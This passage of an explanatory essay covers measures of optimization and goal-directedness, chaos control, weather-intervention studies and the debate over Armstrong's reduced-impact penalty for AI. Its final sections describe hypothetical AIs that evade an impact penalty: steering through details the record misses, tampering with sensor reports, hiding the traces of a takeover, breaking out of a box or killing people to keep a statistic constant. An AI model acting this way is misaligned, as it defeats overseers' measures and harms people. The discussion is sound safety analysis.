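An observer who knows which outcomes are equally good can therefore use very large cells without losing any optimization. This is difficult in practice because the partition depends on the preferences. Somebody who cares about one of the ten irrelevant bits needs a different record, and an observer who doesn't know what a system is aiming at can't tell which details are safe to drop.

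### Certain success and the direction of divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put the default first. The disturbance is then infinite whenever an action rules out something that could have happened by default, and the optimization is infinite whenever an action guarantees the best outcome, unless that outcome was already certain. With the new distribution first, guaranteeing the best outcome counts as only the ordinary number of bits. Van Erven and Harremoës show that restricting a distribution to a set of outcomes, without changing their relative chances, gives a divergence of minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, which is also Yudkowsky's score for achieving the best outcome.

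| Chance that the lamp is on | Bits with the default first | Bits with the new distribution first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 |

In the first direction, the score grows without limit as reliability improves, rising by roughly 1.7 bits each time the chance of failure falls by a factor of ten. This may suit an engineer whose lamp must never go out, but it seems odd for a lamp that would have been on half the time anyway.

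The direction also affects how optimization scores combine. Suppose two independent switches are each worth one point when on, and somebody sets each to be on with probability 0.9. With the default first, the disturbance is 1.47 bits, but the optimization is only 1.25. A distribution in which the switches agree more often would achieve the same average of 1.8 points with less disturbance, so the formula counts part of the disturbance as waste even though both switches are useful. With the new distribution first, the optimization for two switches is exactly twice that for one. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought it would be natural to have a rule for adding up independent pieces of optimization, as there is for information, but they hadn't worked one out.

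Reversing the direction doesn't affect the proof about equally good outcomes. For this example, it seems the better choice.

### A jackpot that never happens

In both directions, the measure still depends partly on which outcomes are listed. Suppose somebody adds to the list a jackpot worth 1,000 points that has zero probability, both by default and when somebody biases the lamp's switch. With the default first, a distribution that leaves the switch alone and gives the jackpot a probability of 0.0004 is as good as a switch biased to 0.9, but its disturbance is only about 0.0006 bits. The optimization for biasing the switch therefore falls from 0.74 bits to almost nothing, although the lamp, the switch and their probabilities have not changed.

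MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected their own utility-based version of Yudkowsky's score partly because an impossible outcome could change it. Garrabrant's proposal, which they found "not obviously weird", has much the same defect, because it takes the minimum over all distributions, including ones that no available action would produce.

Putting the new distribution first excludes an impossible jackpot, since giving it any probability would require infinitely many bits. But if the jackpot has a one in a million chance by default, biasing the switch scores less than 0.003 bits in this order. A defender could reply that someone able to raise the jackpot's chance that much would achieve as much with very little effort. That is fair if some action can raise it. If none can, we could compare only distributions that available actions produce, but then somebody has to list the actions as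 well as the outcomes.

### Luck and aim

A measure that separates useful disturbance from waste can still count luck as steering. Suppose a hill deflects 97% of storms to the uninhabited district and the other three districts get 1% each. Compared with the same coast without the hill, the hill scores 2.99 bits, the same as the machine, although the hill isn't there because of where it sends storms. Subtracting probabilities cancels the effect of the butterfly's flap but not the hill's, because the hill's effect is predictable.

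A sceptical commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's measure. In the example, a person can press one button to produce the best possible world or another to produce a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more because the measure depends only on which world results, not on how the person brought it about. Garrabrant's measure doesn't depend on how the person did it either.

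One remedy is to vary the starting conditions and see whether the system still reaches the target. Suppose people move between the four districts, so that each is the empty one equally often. The machine still sends 97% of storms to whichever district is empty. The hill keeps sending them to the same district, which is empty in only a quarter of the tests. That is no better than the default, so the hill now scores zero, while the machine still scores 2.99 bits.

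This test works only because we varied where the people are. If we vary the strength of the storms instead, both the hill and the machine may pass. The weight given to each condition also matters. If the original district is empty in nine tests out of ten and the other districts split the remaining tests equally, the hill scores 1.48 bits. Flint's perturbations raise a similar question about how far to push a system, since *The ground of optimization* points out that even a very robust system stops heading for its target when pushed past some limit.

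The test can also fail to detect real aim. Suppose engineers built the hill to protect the towns. The hill would still send storms to the old district after people moved, because the engineers steered before the test began. If the system includes the engineers and the test allows them ten years, they may build another hill. Whether there is steering therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system and how long they wait.

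*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that includes this kind of variation in the calculation. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The measure is how much better we can predict the mouse's movements by supposing it wants the cheese than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, we consider every level of success it could have and, for each one, use the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

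A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits (0.69 and 0.19 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time and scores zero, but it would score 1 bit if the cheese were always on the right. Varying the cheese's position therefore distinguishes a mouse that follows the cheese from one that only happens to find it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable, though the paper notes that such cases could be given a negative sign.

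MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal on a four-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. They enlarged the goal from a single corner square to a region that ran up to four squares along each of two edges, and measured an optimal agent for each version. The agent's score for pursuing the official goal fell as the goal became easier, because more kinds of behaviour would have reached it. But its score stayed high when measured against the goal that a computer search found to best explain its behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it appeared strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one it had.

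The choice of outcomes therefore becomes a choice of variables. If the variables include the agent's own actions, any agent that behaves predictably can get the maximum score, because some goal consists of doing exactly what it did. The score can also be misleadingly low if the variables leave out what the agent is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues add that recording a variable in two categories instead of many may change the result. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides for a goal, so a low score doesn't rule one out.

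The results also depend on the conditions under which the system is observed. Two agents with almost identical rules can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. Deliberately changing the conditions might show whether a goal predicts behaviour everywhere or only fits the cases already seen, but MacDermott and colleagues leave that to future work.

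## When does coarse-graining hide real steering?

A low score can mean that nobody steered, or that the partition leaves out what somebody chose. Coarse-graining hides steering that selects among outcomes in the same cell, or that changes the variables the observer kept by less than they ordinarily vary.

A card trick is an example of selecting within a cell. Suppose a dealer tries to draw the ace of spades from a full pack and always succeeds. The default chance is 1 in 52, so an observer who records the exact card measures 5.7 bits. An observer who records only the suit measures 2 bits, because a quarter of the cards are spades. The other 3.7 bits measure the selection of the ace from the thirteen spades, and repeating the trick doesn't recover them if the observer still records only suits.

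If the effect is only small, more observations help. Suppose pumping lowers a river's average level by 2 cm, while the daily level varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the levels follow a bell curve, one reading gives on average d²/(2 ln 2) bits of evidence that the pump is running, where d is the shift in standard deviations. Here d is 0.1, so each reading gives about 0.007 bits. If the readings were independent, collecting 5 bits, which corresponds to odds of 32 to 1, would take about 700 of them.

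Early attempts to weaken hurricanes had this problem. In September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the ring of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy there (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*). The project that followed, Stormfury, ran until 1981 without confirming a robust effect. Storms also strengthen and weaken naturally, so researchers can't tell from a few weakened storms whether seeding had a small effect or none.

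### Small pushes on a chaotic system

Physicists worked out in 1990 how to steer a chaotic system with very small pushes.

A chaotic system keeps passing close to motions that would repeat forever if it followed them exactly, but these motions are unstable, so it soon drifts away. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) proposed choosing one of these motions and holding the system on it with tiny adjustments to a single parameter. In the simplest case, the motion is a fixed point, a state that the system's rule leaves unchanged. Nearby states approach the fixed point along one direction and move away from it along another. The controller waits until the system comes close, then changes the parameter just enough to put the next state on the approaching direction. The system then moves towards the fixed point by itself, and the adjustment can go back to zero.

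They tested the method on the Hénon map, a rule that turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (A − x² + 0.3y, x). With A at 1.4, x wanders chaotically between about −1.8 and 1.8, and there is a fixed point at x = 0.884. If the controller can change A by at most p, the average wait before it captures the system grows in proportion to p<sup>−γ</sup> as p shrinks, where

γ = 1 + ½ ln|λ<sub>u</sub>| / ln(1/|λ<sub>s</sub>|)

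λ<sub>u</sub> and λ<sub>s</sub> are the factors by which one step multiplies a small distance from the fixed point along the unstable and stable directions. Their sizes here are 1.92 and 0.156, so γ is about 1.18. Making the largest allowed adjustment ten times smaller therefore makes the wait about 15 times longer. Simulations from 128 random starting points agreed fairly well with the formula. With random noise added, the state stayed near the fixed point but sometimes escaped, and the controller had to wait to capture it again.

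An observer who records x at every step sees the steering at once, because x stops wandering, but one who records only whether x is between −2 and 2 sees no change. Someone who records the parameter rounded to one decimal place also sees no change if the adjustments stay below 0.05, even though these adjustments hold the system in place.

A chaotic system can take a long time to come close to a chosen state on its own. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how to avoid most of the wait with a small early push, whose effect grows exponentially and takes the system to that state. The method still works with a little noise or small errors in the model. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experimental confirmation in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*.

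In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the controlled system reached a small region in about 10 units of time, when it would typically have taken about 10<sup>10</sup> without control. If an uncontrolled system is equally likely to arrive at any time over that period, the chance of arriving within the first 10 units is about one in a billion, so arriving that early counts as about 30 bits. But an observer who records only whether the system ever arrives, and not when, would credit the controller with almost nothing, because the system would probably have got there anyway.

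### A spacecraft on its way to a comet

The spacecraft ISEE-3 used an unstable orbit in a similar way. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind from a halo orbit, a loop around a point between the Earth and the Sun. Small deviations from such an orbit grow, so the spacecraft needed regular corrections. Robert Farquhar, who directed its flight, realized that this instability also meant very small manoeuvres could send it to different destinations.

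ISEE-3 left its halo orbit on 10 June 1982 and flew past the Moon five times, as *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory* describes. The last pass, about 120 km above the surface in December 1983, sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985 it crossed the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner. Farquhar (1998), in *The Flight of ISEE-3/ICE*, calls this the first encounter with a comet.

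A record of the spacecraft's destinations shows the steering clearly. But through most of 1983, a record that listed its location only as "near the Earth and the Moon" would have been the same whether the craft was on its way to the comet or would never leave.

Rounding the velocity could hide the choice too. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives the tracking accuracy as 0.3 to 2 cm per second. Over the 629 days between the last lunar pass and the comet, an uncorrected difference of 2 cm per second adds up to about 1,100 km, even ignoring how gravity can amplify it. Rounding velocities to the nearest metre per second would usually put both courses in the same cell.

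The manoeuvres were small partly because the navigators fired the engine when the spacecraft was closest to the Earth, which saved fuel. Knowing where a push will have the most effect can greatly reduce the force needed.

### Staying in one wing

Lorenz's simplest model of chaos has three variables, x, y and z. Its state traces a butterfly-shaped path, with x positive in one wing and negative in the other. The state circles in one wing for a while, then switches to the other, and the switches are hard to predict far ahead.

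Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the state in one wing of the attractor. They ran one simulation as "nature" and gave the controller only noisy observations of it. Every eight steps, the controller combined the latest observations with three slightly different estimates of the current state and ran a forecast from each. If at least one forecast switched wings, the controller took the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't, scaled it down to a fixed small size, and added it to nature at each of the next seven steps.

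Pushes of size 0.05, chosen with forecasts covering about four trips around a wing, kept the state in one wing throughout a run of 8,000 steps. At the average rate in the paper, an uncontrolled system would switch wings about 46 times in that period. Pushes just above 0.04 worked even if the controller could change only y or only z. A push of that size is 3% of the typical observation error and an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the state. Miyoshi and Sun found randomly chosen pushes ineffective, so the size of the pushes doesn't explain the result.

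An observer who records the wing at every step sees the steering. A single record of the chosen wing counts as only 1 bit, because the wings are mirror images and an uncontrolled system is equally likely to be in either one at any moment. An observer who records only z can't tell the wings apart. They might still notice that something had changed, because the controlled state moves about 40% less per step, but they couldn't find out which wing the controller was steering toward.

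Looking at each push separately can also hide the steering. Many rounds of pushes failed to prevent the switch that was coming. When Miyoshi and Sun left those rounds out, control with small pushes became much less successful, so the apparent failures must have been adding up. (With large pushes the opposite happened, and leaving out the unsuccessful and unnecessary ones improved control.)

*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) uses the same test but chooses the pushes differently. Forecasters routinely adjust a model's state to fit new observations. The paper treats the goal as if it were a future observation, and the push is the adjustment that would make the forecast fit the goal.

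### Simulated storms

Lorenz's model has three variables and a weather model has millions, so successfully steering the first is weak evidence that the second can be steered. Researchers have been moving towards more complex models. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in another simplified system, with only partial and imperfect observations available to the controller.

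In *A Control Simulation Experiment for August 2014 Severe Rainfall Event*, Maejima and Miyoshi (2022) added small disturbances to a regional weather model at every time step for one simulated hour, with wind disturbances limited to 0.1 metres per second. The largest six-hour rainfall at any point fell from 210 mm to 118 mm. Maejima and Miyoshi describe the disturbances as beyond human engineering because they covered every variable at every point of the model's grid. The effect was smaller when they disturbed fewer layers of the atmosphere, according to their conference slides.

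Sawada and colleagues set stricter limits on how a controller could change a simulated tropical cyclone. It could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the eye. It acted once an hour for 72 hours, using one-hour forecasts, with the goal of weakening the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings, each allowing the controller to change fewer places than the one before. The first five weakened the storm by similar amounts, and the most restrictive failed.

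The successful removals clustered about 250 km from the eye and weakened the tall clouds around it. The smallest interventions may need less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with around 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But they are still substantial locally, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by roughly a quarter to a half.

This steering shows up in a record of central pressure or maximum wind, but not in the average humidity of the whole simulated area. That area covers four million square kilometres, so removing 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air over 1,000 square kilometres lowers the average by about 0.0001 grams per kilogram, roughly an eightieth of the error the study assumes for a single humidity reading.

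Sawada and colleagues say they don't aim to show that people can control cyclones. They tested one idealized storm, used the same model to simulate the storm and to forecast it, and left the overall success rate to later work. Real forecasters use models that differ from the atmosphere, so a real controller would probably do worse. But the study avoids a flaw in earlier work, which compared a controlled storm with one exact uncontrolled simulation and so assumed that the controller could predict indefinitely far ahead.

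A simulation can also respond in ways the atmosphere wouldn't. In an experiment with realistic weather in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), large interventions sometimes made the simulation physically inconsistent and stopped it. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for interventions using forecasting models trained on data, because conventional weather models take a lot of computation to run many times. The search is faster, but it could find an intervention that changes the forecast and would have little effect on real rain.

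Miyoshi and Sun want any future use of their method to keep the weather within its natural variability, for example by moving extreme rain away from a vulnerable place without affecting the global climate. If they succeeded, the steering would appear in a map of one day's rain but, by design, not in a record of the climate.

### Order that a total doesn't record

In the spin echo, which the physicist Erwin Hahn reported in 1950, a detail that seems irrelevant in a coarse record determines what happens later.

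Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, a radio pulse can make them point the same way and rotate together, which produces a signal in a nearby coil. The field is never perfectly even, so some nuclei rotate faster than others. They soon point in all directions, so their effects cancel and the signal disappears. Hahn found that a second pulse could bring it back. If the second pulse comes one millisecond after the first, the signal returns about one millisecond after that.

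The simplest version of the experiment uses a second pulse that reverses the sign of every angle, so 120° becomes −120°. Suppose a sample has three nuclei, all starting at 0°. Relative to the average rotation, the slow one turns −120° per millisecond, the medium one stays still and the fast one turns 120°. The table compares this sample with another that has the same three angles just before the second pulse, but with the slow and fast nuclei swapped.

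| Moment | Sample that started aligned (slow, medium, fast) | Sample with slow and fast exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before the pulse | −120°, 0°, 120° | 120°, 0°, −120° |
| Just after the pulse | 120°, 0°, −120° | −120°, 0°, 120° |
| One millisecond later | 0°, 0°, 0° | 120°, 0°, −120° |

Before the pulse, both samples have a total signal of zero. Even a list of the three angles doesn't distinguish them unless it also gives each nucleus's speed. The same pulse restores the full signal in one sample and none in the other. An observer who records only the total signal would put both samples in one cell and couldn't predict which one will produce an echo.

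The order fades over time because nuclei disturb one another and drift to places where the field is different, which randomly changes their rotation. The second pulse can't undo those changes, so the echo weakens as the wait gets longer, and eventually the total contains all the useful information about the signal.

The experimenter doesn't know the speed or angle of any particular nucleus, and only needs to know that each one will keep rotating at its own speed and that the pulse affects them all in the same way. People can therefore use fine details to steer even when they can't measure them individually.

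### What prediction costs

Most steering through chaos does require measurements, and their cost favours the coarse description. If an error doubles every d days, a starting error ε becomes ε2<sup>t/d</sup> after t days. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ is therefore useful for

t = d log₂(Δ/ε)

Halving the starting error extends the warning by only one doubling time, so each further doubling time requires one more bit of precision, just as each further step of the doubling map required one more digit. If errors double every three days, which is Lorenz's estimate for large-scale weather patterns, fifteen more days of warning require measurements 32 times as precise. If they double every three hours, one more day requires measurements 256 times as precise.

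Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a page for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how long a ball's path stays predictable on a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces without friction between three discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. Every bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five, which loses about 2.3 bits of information about the position. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. Measuring the position more precisely would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the velocity less certain as the position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond twelve bounces.

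Heninger writes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. A reviewer on LessWrong accepted the mathematics but disputed this conclusion, citing professional pinball players, who can reportedly keep a ball in play for days. Heninger's explanation is that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. That explains their success, but it also means that unpredictable bounces don't set the limit on a player's score.

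Another reply under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that speed, good forecasts and force can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts quickly needs only short forecasts and weak pushes. For example, fast control systems confine the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor without being especially clever.

Suppose a player could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the next nudge could bring it back to 0.1 mm, so the ball could follow a chosen path for a thousand bounces. Doing this with a single launch would take about 2,300 bits of precision at the start, far beyond the atomic limit. With corrections, the player needs about the same total but can gather it along the way, with about 2.3 new bits from each measurement.

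AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers weather partly controllable if the controller adjusts its actions every day. It objects to a different kind of plan, such as one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and a long chain of events leads from there to disaster. It calls such plans ridiculous because some link in the chain will be unpredictable.

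That seems right if the AI makes one remark and does nothing else, but the argument is much weaker if the AI can observe the results and speak again. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also points out that the argument from chaos, taken at face value, would show that humans can't carry out plans either. The post adds that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, even though double pendulums are a standard example of chaos. As with the spin echo, this doesn't require a detailed forecast of the motion it suppresses.

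*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the broader assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would have practically unlimited power. One reader replied that intelligence consists of acting to make intended outcomes more likely, which is different from passively predicting them. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of optimization. It also means that a limit on predicting an undisturbed system isn't automatically a limit on steering it.

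### When it is safe to ignore the details

An observer can safely ignore fine variables when nobody in the situation can both predict how changing them would affect the outcomes that matter and make the change. Steering requires both abilities. Anyone can release a butterfly, but nobody can predict how that will affect next month's storms. Astronomers can't steer eclipses, even though they can predict them to the second, because they can't move the Moon.

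The prediction has to be about the effect of an available action, but it doesn't have to cover every detail. If it did, the condition would wrongly allow an observer to ignore the angles of the nuclei in a spin echo, since the experimenter doesn't know any of them individually.

Whether the condition holds depends on the time horizon. Today's water vapour near a cyclone may be safe to ignore when asking about next year's storms, but unsafe when asking about tomorrow's wind if somebody can run Sawada and colleagues' controller. Knowing when a detail's effects become unpredictable also isn't enough to justify ignoring it if the controller can act again before then. Miyoshi and Sun's controller stayed in control for 8,000 steps, though it never forecast close to that far ahead.

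The condition has to cover groups as well as individuals. Neither a forecaster without an aircraft nor a pilot without a forecast can steer a storm alone, but they might be able to if they talk to each other.

An observer who can't rule out steering doesn't always have to record every fine variable. In the chaos experiments, the comet mission and the simulated storms, dated records of a few large-scale quantities were enough to reveal the result. The fine variables were needed to predict the result or explain how it happened. The dealer's ace is different because the target is a single card within a suit, so an observer who suspects the dealer has to look at the card.

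## What happens when an agent is penalized for changing coarse outcomes?

An agent that loses points whenever the record changes has a reason to look for ways to steer that the record does not show, unlike in the dealer's trick and the simulated storms, where nobody was trying to keep the record unchanged. Armstrong's 2012 proposal for limiting an AI's effect on the world would give an agent this reason, and people soon disagreed about what such an agent would do.

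### A penalty built from many measurements

Armstrong's example in *The mathematics of reduced impact* is an AI that earns points for making up to a thousand paperclips. A very capable AI could do enormous damage even while pursuing such a small goal. Armstrong therefore wanted the AI to lose points for changing the world much, whether for better or worse.

He proposed to define the cells by a huge list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Worlds with very similar results on all of them share a cell. The AI estimates each cell's probability with and without itself and is penalized for the differences. The measurements don't have to be important in themselves. The hope is that an AI couldn't seize power without changing at least one of them.

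Armstrong saw several weaknesses himself. An AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping GDP steady or, more plausibly, tamper with whatever reports GDP to it. The penalty might also miss harm if a cell groups together worlds that people would find very different, or penalize harmless actions if the cells separate worlds that people consider virtually identical.

Armstrong and Levinstein later wrote the AI's total score as

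U = u − μR

where u is the number of points for the task, R is the measured impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that no success at the task could pay for an unlimited amount of impact.

### Putting the weather back

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an AI with such a penalty would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the coarse path it would have taken without the AI. He wrote that giving some cells more weight than others wouldn't help, and it seemed to him that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize was likely to make it exert a great deal of power.

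This could happen in a hypothetical paperclip factory. An AI earns 1 point for making the paperclips, but it can foresee that the factory's heat will raise the chance of a storm hitting the nearby town from 25% to 35%. R is the largest change in the probability of any cell, and μ is 20. The AI can do nothing, make the paperclips, or make them and build a weather-control system that brings the chance of a storm hitting the town back to 25%.

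| Plan | Score if the record covers only storms | Score if it also covers electricity use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the clips | −1 | −1 |
| Make the clips and control the weather | 1 | −14 |

When the outcomes record only storms, the most drastic plan has the highest score. Raising μ doesn't change this, because the plan's penalty is zero. In the last column, the weather system is certain to move the country's electricity use from "normal" to "high". The probability of the most likely cell, "no storm in town, normal use", then falls from 75% to zero, which lowers the score by 15 points.

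The last column is close to the first reply from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. He shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the general approach but thought this criticism failed. The AI can always do nothing, so if its task is worth at most 1 point, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that reliably reaches 1 for massive nanotechnology but is smaller than the gain for at least one useful action. Christiano thought this was not so hard if the AI should have very little effect on the chosen cells.

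Yudkowsky answered that butterfly effects would spread even from a sealed box, so every action except the "null action" would incur a huge penalty. The AI would then always choose the null action and use whatever freedom that action's definition left open. This makes "doing nothing" a cell, and the AI can choose among the finer outcomes inside it. If an empty screen counts as doing nothing, for example, the AI might still choose exactly when the screen goes blank. With 1,024 distinguishable moments, that choice could carry ten bits of information.

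### The sneeze and the theorem

Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons around a circuit may alter next month's weather, but it barely changes the probability the AI assigns to any particular storm, so the effect cancels, as it did for the butterfly's flap.

Yudkowsky replied with a story in which somebody asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and the AI says yes. The answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realizes this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

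Christiano replied with the model in which a hurricane forms if an odd number of small events happen, which resolves the problem in the story as long as the AI can't trace the path from the sneeze to the storm. The model also shows why it is misleading to describe the incentive as "forcing the world back onto its path". An AI with Armstrong's penalty has to preserve the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, and it does so best by leaving unpredictable weather alone. If it forced the next storm into any one of the four districts, it would shift the probabilities by 3/4, as the storm machine does.

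Another commenter then replaced the sneeze with a more predictable effect. Suppose the program halts only if a certain theorem is true, and the theorem is a step towards a discovery in applied physics that leads to a new way of producing energy. A capable AI might predict that answering "yes" would change the economy, even without knowing the details. Yudkowsky congratulated the commenter, because his own objection needed only one predictable effect of this kind. In his version, the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

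The same commenter pointed out that refusing to answer could be worse, since people who get no answer may build a different AI. But Armstrong's AI compares the world with one where a random event erases its output. If the AI outputs nothing, people see the same empty result and react the same way, so the penalty is zero however large the consequences are.

Yudkowsky's argument works only if the AI can foresee a change in the recorded probabilities and reverse it by means that the record misses. The task must also be worth more than the remaining penalty, or the AI would do better to do nothing. Christiano's argument works only if the task's value is limited, the AI has an inactive option with almost no penalty, and the cells would register any massive intervention. Yudkowsky seems right about the incentive when the side effect is predictable and the list of measurements is poor, but he seems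 wrong about side effects that the AI cannot predict if the penalty is calculated by subtracting probabilities.

### An hour in a sealed box

Christiano defended a narrow version of the proposal, with conditions chosen so that the theorem wouldn't apply either. The AI works on a question in an insulated box. After thirty minutes, somebody destroys everything in the box except a small memory register that contains the answer. People open the box and read the register only after an hour. The penalty covers only what happens outside the box during that hour, and the AI compares its probabilities if a random switch lets its actions take effect with its probabilities if the switch blocks them.

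Reading the answer may change history, but the reading happens after the hour ends, so the AI gains nothing by cancelling the consequences.

Yudkowsky asked whether this amounted to an AI that cares only about the next hour, gives a short answer and is then destroyed. If so, the safety came from those restrictions, not from the impact measure. Christiano agreed that he had only formalized the instruction to stay in the box, and said he had kept arguing only to show that butterfly effects didn't make the formalization fail. He doubted that anyone could define "the inside of the box" or "the next hour" for an AI, and was very sceptical that anyone could stop it from choosing a harmful answer.

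His version adds to the restrictions Yudkowsky listed. An AI that cared only about the next hour might still break into other people's computers during that hour to improve its answer. The penalty discourages this if the break-in would change what happens outside the box.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a box for a different purpose, to hide whether the AI is running. People outside then don't react to the AI's mere existence, so any measured impact comes from its decisions.

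Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to let the AI's answer have consequences. If the AI is off, another device sends a random message. The AI compares worlds where it sent a message only with worlds where the device sent the same one. If the message is "yes", the theorem and its effects on energy production appear in both worlds, so the AI has no reason to undo them. The method blocks every route of influence except the message, but they warn that the message can still be very dangerous. A commenter had suggested much the same method in 2012, using a program that only waits and then prints the AI's answer.

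### Adding more measurements

Armstrong responded to Yudkowsky by proposing more measurements, especially chaotic ones. He suggested that the AI might be able to predict how its success would affect a stock market index, but perhaps not how it would affect the index's volatility. The best measurements would react unpredictably to small disturbances and predictably to large ones. If the AI could predict even the chaotic measurements well enough to see a difference, it would face a large penalty for any action and would do nothing.

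He also wanted a single deviation to count in full, just as a guard shouldn't relax because all but one of the cameras show no intruder. For the same reason, he proposed using the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't avoid the penalty by seizing control and altering the record later. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set every measurement to any value it liked, so the penalty has to take effect before then.

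Several commenters found this unconvincing. One argued that not knowing where to look for flaws doesn't count in a design's favour, and guessed that a clever person would find a loophole in a large set of such constraints about 1% of the time. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Others worried that the AI's program can contain only sensor readings or estimates, never the amount of iron in the atmosphere itself. Armstrong thought that imprecise definitions were acceptable as long as the quantities they defined would change if the AI behaved badly. In the later paper, the "closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist.

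Whether more measurements make the penalty stricter depends on the formula. Armstrong and Levinstein define a cell by the values of all the measurements together and suggest that R could be the largest change in the probability of any single cell. For the machine that sends every storm to the uninhabited district, R is 3/4 with four cells. If the record also includes ten unrelated switches, each equally likely to be on or off, there are 4,096 cells and R falls to 3/4,096, or about 0.0007, because the same effect is spread over more cells. With billions of measurements, an AI could rearrange the world and receive almost no penalty, provided that the results were still spread over enough cells.

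Shiller's probability shift stays at 3/4 with or without the switches, since refining the cells cannot lower it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that other versions of their formula could work, but this one seems clearly better for a long list of measurements.

Even with a good formula for the penalty R, someone must still choose its weight, μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. Suppose a careful plan completes half the task, for 0.5 points, with an R of 0.2. A takeover completes the whole task, for 1 point, and hides its traces well enough that R is only 0.3. At a μ of 4, both plans score below zero, so the AI does nothing. At a μ of 3, the careful plan scores −0.1 and the takeover scores 0.1. No value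 of μ makes the careful plan score higher than both the takeover and doing nothing.

### Which world to compare with

Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page on AIs designed to have few side effects, considers a penalty based on the expected distance between two worlds instead of a difference in probabilities. If anything the AI does disturbs the weather, this penalty might not deter it from sending a hurricane wherever it chooses, because the air molecules would have moved anyway.

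Such an AI also has a reason to make the weather less chaotic. In an invented example, it has ten tasks, and each one reshuffles the next storm among four districts. The expected penalty is 3/4 per task, or 7.5 in total. If the AI uses the first task to install a system that sends every later storm to one fixed district, the penalty is still 3/4 for the first task but zero for the other nine. Computing the penalty by subtracting probabilities reverses the incentive, because the penalty is then zero for ordinary tasks and 3/4 for installing the system.

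Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with somebody's knowledge of it, and might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Whether the AI could do this without penalty depends on how outcomes are divided into cells. If a poison kills exactly one of a million residents at random, each resident's risk rises by only one in a million, but the number of poisoning deaths changes from zero to one with certainty, so a penalty based on that number would apply.

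An agent may still do harm by cancelling the predictable effects of its task. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate constant. Exempting all the consequences of a completed task from the penalty would prevent this, but an AI told to paint cars pink could then use self-replicating nanomachines without being penalized for their spread. People want the exemption to cover effects such as owners noticing their pink cars, but not the spread of the machines. According to Arbital, a rule based only on the size of effects probably can't make this distinction. It suggests that a measure of size could still be useful for bringing a plan's largest effects to the operators' attention.

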